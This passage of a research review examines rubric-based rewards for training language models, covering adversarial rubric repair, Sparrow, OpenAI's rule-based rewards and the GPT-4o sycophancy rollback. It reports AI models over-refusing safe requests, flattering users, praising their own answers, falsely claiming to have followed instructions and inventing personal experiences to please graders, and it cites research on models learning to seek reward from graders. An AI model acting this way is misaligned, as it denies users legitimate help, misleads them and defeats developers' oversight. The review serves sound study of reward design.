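If most of the benefit comes from better criteria, a developer might look for faults in them in advance. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with a language model that imitates a cheating policy. It writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the list of criteria until the answer no longer gets full marks. The list is final after at most seven rounds.

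In one example, a rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the city's location.

Scoring with lists repaired this way identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the strongest alternative and 70.1% for lists that the same model wrote directly from the prompt. When the process built test answers that weren't meant to exploit the lists, accuracy was 72.8%, so the deliberate search for exploits accounted for much of the gain. In training, the repaired lists gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and test.

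Repairing the criteria before training keeps the reward's meaning constant and requires no rubric writer during the run. It can't prevent saturation, which affects even flawless criteria. Its success also depends on whether the attacking model finds the same tricks as a policy that makes thousands of attempts. Yazdani and colleagues' method is a compromise that keeps the criteria but re-estimates how difficult and informative they are as the policy learns.

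### What change costs

GRPO can work with a changing list of criteria as long as all answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria at a given step. However, the reward curve no longer measures progress. On one HarnessRL training prompt about filter paper, the average reward fell from 100.0 to 32.8 between steps 130 and 260 because the criteria had become stricter, while a reference judge's rating of the answers rose from 58.1 to 61.0. Developers who use a changing list therefore need a separate, fixed test to measure progress.

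Revisions can also undo one another. In an extended version of Wu and colleagues' system, 18.2% of the changes to criteria accepted late in training reversed a recent change. HarnessRL reduced this to 1.6% by recording earlier changes and measuring each proposal's effect before accepting it. Wu and colleagues likewise found that revising the list without a memory of past revisions gained only 0.1 to 0.3 points over keeping the initial list fixed.

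Making criteria stricter to fix one problem may create another. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Wu and colleagues' method reduced the share of answer pairs tied at high scores from 15.6% to 13.0%, but ties at low scores rose from 12.0% to 13.3%, probably because the stricter criteria had become too hard for the policy to meet.

Revising the criteria during training adds varying amounts of time. HarnessRL took 1.6 times as long per step as training on frozen criteria, although it reached its best result sooner, after 17.5 hours on the cluster instead of 20.4. Wu and colleagues' system used about 2.7 million tokens per step to analyse answers and revise the list. Pausing training for each revision nearly doubled the training time. Running revisions in the background added only about 5%, but it meant scoring some answers with a slightly outdated list.

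A model that writes criteria has blind spots, and updating the criteria more often doesn't remove them. Online Rubrics Elicitation prompts o3-mini to base every new criterion on something in one of the two answers rather than on its own knowledge. This keeps the criteria relevant, but if no answer to the headache question mentions blood thinners, comparing answers can't reveal the omission. Even with HarnessRL's checks, human annotators judged that only 82.5% of a sample of accepted revisions addressed the fault they were meant to fix.

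RACE can reinforce its old list's mistakes. It trains its rubric writer on pairs of answers that the old list of criteria barely separated, and rewards a new list for widening the gap in the same direction. If the old list slightly preferred the worse answer, perhaps because that answer was longer or praised itself, the rubric writer gets a higher reward for strengthening that preference. These close pairs are the ones that most need a new criterion, but they are also where the old ranking is least reliable.

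## Reports from developers of deployed models

Developers' reports on deployed models are weak evidence on whether a checklist or an overall score makes the better reward. A company preparing a model for release changes many things at once, rarely trains a second copy without a given change, and chooses afterwards what to publish, whereas most of the experiments so far trained small policies and tried to change one thing at a time. The reports are more useful for showing how developers combine checklists with overall scores and which faults they considered serious enough to fix.

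### Separate rules beside a preference score

DeepMind combined both kinds of scoring in Sparrow, a research chatbot that could search the web. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules that applied to every conversation, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Paid raters tried to make the chatbot break a specific rule and recorded whether it had. A reward model trained on these verdicts estimated the probability that a conversation broke a given rule. A second reward model, trained on raters' choices between replies, scored general quality.

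In reinforcement learning, the reward was the average of the rule scores plus the preference score, each normalised first, with small programmed rewards for valid and concise replies. Sparrow also drafted eight replies at a time and showed the user the best one. For that choice, the researchers used the geometric mean of the rule scores, which a single failure lowers more than it lowers the ordinary mean used in training. If a reply is certain to follow 22 rules but has a 1% chance of following a 23rd, the ordinary mean is 0.96 and the geometric mean is 0.82.

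Glaese and colleagues also had raters judge 1,078 conversations both on the specific rules and on one general question, whether the chatbot had said anything harmful. The raters' agreement, corrected for chance like κ, was 0.53 on whether any specific harm rule had been broken and 0.37 on the general question. A classifier that read each rule also detected violations better than one trained on a single safe/unsafe label. It ranked a violating conversation above a compliant one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the other. The classifier result is weaker evidence because the two classifiers differed in design and the test labels came from the specific rules.

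When raters probed Sparrow for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a kind of harm that no specific rule covered. Reinforcement learning also made Sparrow favour stereotypes slightly more on average. On one test of gender bias, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 is balanced and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. A chatbot can show such a bias without any single reply breaking the rule against stereotypes, so scoring replies one at a time would not detect it, whether by rules or by an overall score.

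When people deliberately tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations, but training didn't help with five of the rules, including those against medical and legal advice. The researchers suggest one reason: many of the raters who chose between replies had never worked with the rules and may have preferred replies that broke them. If so, the half of the reward based on raters' preferences encouraged behaviour that the half based on rules penalised.

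### Fitted weights and needless refusals

OpenAI applied a similar combination to the narrower problem of making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wrote yes/no propositions such as "contains a short apology" and "judges the user". The propositions stay fixed, but which ones are desirable depends on the request. For example, a response should apologize and refuse when the user asks for malware, but not when the user asks how to kill a Python process.

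A language model grades each proposition, and the method uses its probability of answering yes instead of a hard verdict. It also multiplies these probabilities to estimate how likely an answer is to fall into each of five classes, from ideal to containing disallowed content. The product works like a logical "and". With φ_i for these probabilities, the total reward for an answer c to a prompt p is

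$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

R_helpful is the score of a reward model trained only on people's judgements of helpfulness. To fit the weights w_i, the researchers had a model write four answers of known rank to each of about 6,700 prompts. They then minimised the following loss over pairs of a better and a worse answer:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

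The loss is zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a polite refusal 1.0 and a set of dangerous instructions 2.5. The rules must then favour the refusal by 2.5 points. If the helpfulness model already scored the refusal one point higher, the rules would not need to add anything. The weights therefore reflect how much correction this reward model needs, whereas the hand-set weights of Gunjal and colleagues reflect only the importance of each criterion.

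In the main experiment, people assessed answers from three large models without knowing which model wrote each one. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

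The model trained on human safety ratings refused 15.3% of safe requests, and the one trained with rules refused 3.0%, but the rule-trained model produced slightly more disallowed content. Its advantage over the helpfulness-only model in avoiding such content was small here but much larger on unsafe prompts from real users. By the automated measure, 96.0% of the rule-trained model's answers to those prompts contained nothing disallowed, compared with 69.3% for the helpfulness-only model and 99.8% for the model trained on human ratings.

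This result does not show that checklists are better than single scores. The human raters had scored answers from 1 to 7, but only about a third of the harmless requests came with an example of a bad refusal. The first model trained on these ratings refused every safe request in the test. Mu and colleagues then added refusals as bad examples and retrained the model, and the table reports the retrained version. They argue that an intermediate dataset can distort instructions in this way, and that applying the rules directly avoids the problem. That is a good reason to skip the dataset, but a judge giving an overall score could skip it too, and none of the main comparisons included such a judge.

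The tests of the weights are more informative about checklists. A smaller policy refused 6.3% of safe requests when trained with fitted weights, 9.7% with simple hand-set weights, and 12.3% with the same hand-set weights multiplied by ten. The share of answers free of disallowed content rose in the same order, from 94.5% to 96.2% to 98.6%. (An appendix table appears to swap the headings for these two measures.) Adding the fitted rules to the reward model trained on human safety ratings cut needless refusals from 24.7% to 8.3%, so a short list of rules can correct a specific fault in a learned score.

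OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The company recommends rules for requirements that are easy to state, such as avoiding slang, and human feedback for qualities such as the coherence of an essay.

### A new signal that shifted the balance

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a reward that combines many weighted signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answers. The update added another signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

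OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This is easy to do by accident when the reward is a weighted sum. In an invented example, the user who hit their head hopes to hear that it's nothing. A reassuring answer scores 0.3 lower than a candid one on the primary signal but 0.6 higher on expected thumbs-up. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.12. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the reassuring answer leads by 0.06, although both answers' scores on each signal are unchanged.

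OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. The company's written rules already discouraged sycophancy, but no evaluation in the release process measured it.

OpenAI doesn't specify whether the primary signal was a learned score, a rubric or a mixture, and gives no weights, so the case isn't evidence for or against either design. It does show that after combining a rubric's verdicts into a total, a developer still has to decide how to combine that total with the other signals.

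### Rules written against known tricks

Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was trained with several kinds of reward. Programs checked its answers on mathematics, code and simple instructions. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how, for open-ended requests, K2 itself acted as the critic and compared pairs of answers against written criteria. Three core criteria always applied: clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective tone. Staff wrote further criteria for particular kinds of request.

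Two more rules target reward hacking. An answer must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good answer. The second addresses self-praise, which did the most damage in the experiments with planted biases. A separate check for instruction-following flags answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

These criteria are fixed, but the critic decides how to weigh them and can balance most of them against its own judgement. Moonshot also keeps updating the critic during training, using problems with checkable answers. Most experiments with changing rubrics keep the judge frozen. Moonshot expects the updates to help the critic keep pace with the policy, but the report doesn't compare it with a frozen critic.

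Moonshot admits that the criteria may favour confident answers even when confidence isn't justified. It added the rules against self-assessment to prevent a different fault, but they also penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong", and the clarity criterion rewards a single decisive answer. For the headache question, "this is probably a mild concussion, so rest" could beat an answer saying that nobody can rule out a bleed without an examination. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* doesn't measure how often this happens.

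A month later, researchers at Ant Group published nearly the same pair of rules in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. Most of their published criteria for open-ended writing use graded scores instead of yes/no verdicts. In early runs, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers collected answers with unusually high rewards, sorted the tricks into types, and wrote a defence rubric for all later stages of training. Under that rubric, an answer that praises either the question or itself gets a total reward of zero.

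This veto adds two yes/no checks to an otherwise more flexible score. An answer must pass both, so points won elsewhere can't make up for a boast. Huang and colleagues say the veto prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they publish no run without it. The checks also detect particular patterns, such as a closing note about the answer's completeness, so a policy might still learn a kind of boast that they miss.

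In their experiments with different groups of rubrics, training only on rubrics for creativity and empathy lowered two instruction-following scores by about 6 points each. Training only on instruction-following rubrics lowered the score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. The final model therefore learned instruction-following first and creative tasks second. Its average score over seven tests rose from 65.3 to 70.5, though one of the instruction-following scores still fell by 1.9 points.

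One of their showcase answers shows that a list of criteria can leave out truthfulness. Asked when it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it doesn't have personal experiences and invited the user to share a story. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The style rubric has criteria for an authentic voice, concrete physical detail and natural rhythm, but none for whether the events happened. Huang and colleagues present the answer as a gain in human-likeness. It would have violated Sparrow's rules, which forbid pretending to be human.

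### Discounting a higher checklist score

Developers also correct checklist scores when they evaluate finished models. OpenAI introduced a length adjustment with HealthBench Professional, a later version of its medical test, and the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, sets out the formula. If s is the share of rubric points an answer earns and ℓ its length in characters, the adjusted score is

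$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

The length penalty for HealthBench Professional subtracts 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. The penalty for HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of the original test, subtracts 7.8. Answers from the medical policy of Mahmoud and colleagues grew by about 3,700 characters during training, so the policy would have needed to gain 11 points on the Professional scale to offset the penalty.

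Adjusting for length can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B, whose answers average about 4,100 characters, scores 25.3 after adjustment, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, whose answers average about 1,700, scores 41.2. Without the adjustment, KMed-31B would have led by about 42 to 39, calculated from these figures. The ranking therefore depends on the constant chosen for the adjustment.

A length penalty is also an imperfect proxy. By this formula, an empty answer that earns and loses no rubric points scores 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, because it is 2,000 characters shorter than the neutral length. Developers can also tune their systems to the penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that chains several model calls. Because of the penalty, its developers told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler before cutting drug doses or warning signs. Average length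 fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. This probably helped readers, but in the developers' sample, answers under 2,000 characters had the worst rubric scores because they left out required content.

*Cura 1T* (2026) describes another medical model, whose developers discarded a training round even though it had raised the model's HealthBench scores. Most of the base model's failures on HealthBench were omissions, so the developers trained it on examples that covered the missing points. Its score rose from 50.3 to 60.1 on the Professional test and from 22.2 to 33.2 on the Hard test, but scores fell by 25 and 51 points on a subset of degraded prompts. If the developers picked the subset because its scores had fallen, chance would account for part of the drop. After discarding the round, they removed boilerplate copied from medical chart templates, added cleaner examples and trained for less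 time, which brought the scores to 63.4 on Professional and 37.2 on Hard.

### Learning what the grader wants

In all these repairs, developers treat hacking as a set of habits they can list and penalise. A model might instead learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and supplying it. Behaviour alone rarely reveals whether it has. For example, a model that starts writing code in a style it believes its grader likes may be seeking reward, or it may have concluded that users like that style too.

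To separate these explanations, Højmark and colleagues, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), train a model on invented documents that distinguish the two, for example by stating that the grader rewards one style while users want the other. They then check which one the model follows. They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions more often followed what they had learned about the grader.

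The finding matters for both designs because a reward-seeking policy could try to infer either the items on a fixed list or the preferences of a judge who gives one score. Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run, not different kinds of reward, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of splitting a score into criteria. Isolating that effect would require the same contrastive test on a matched pair of checklist and single-score runs.
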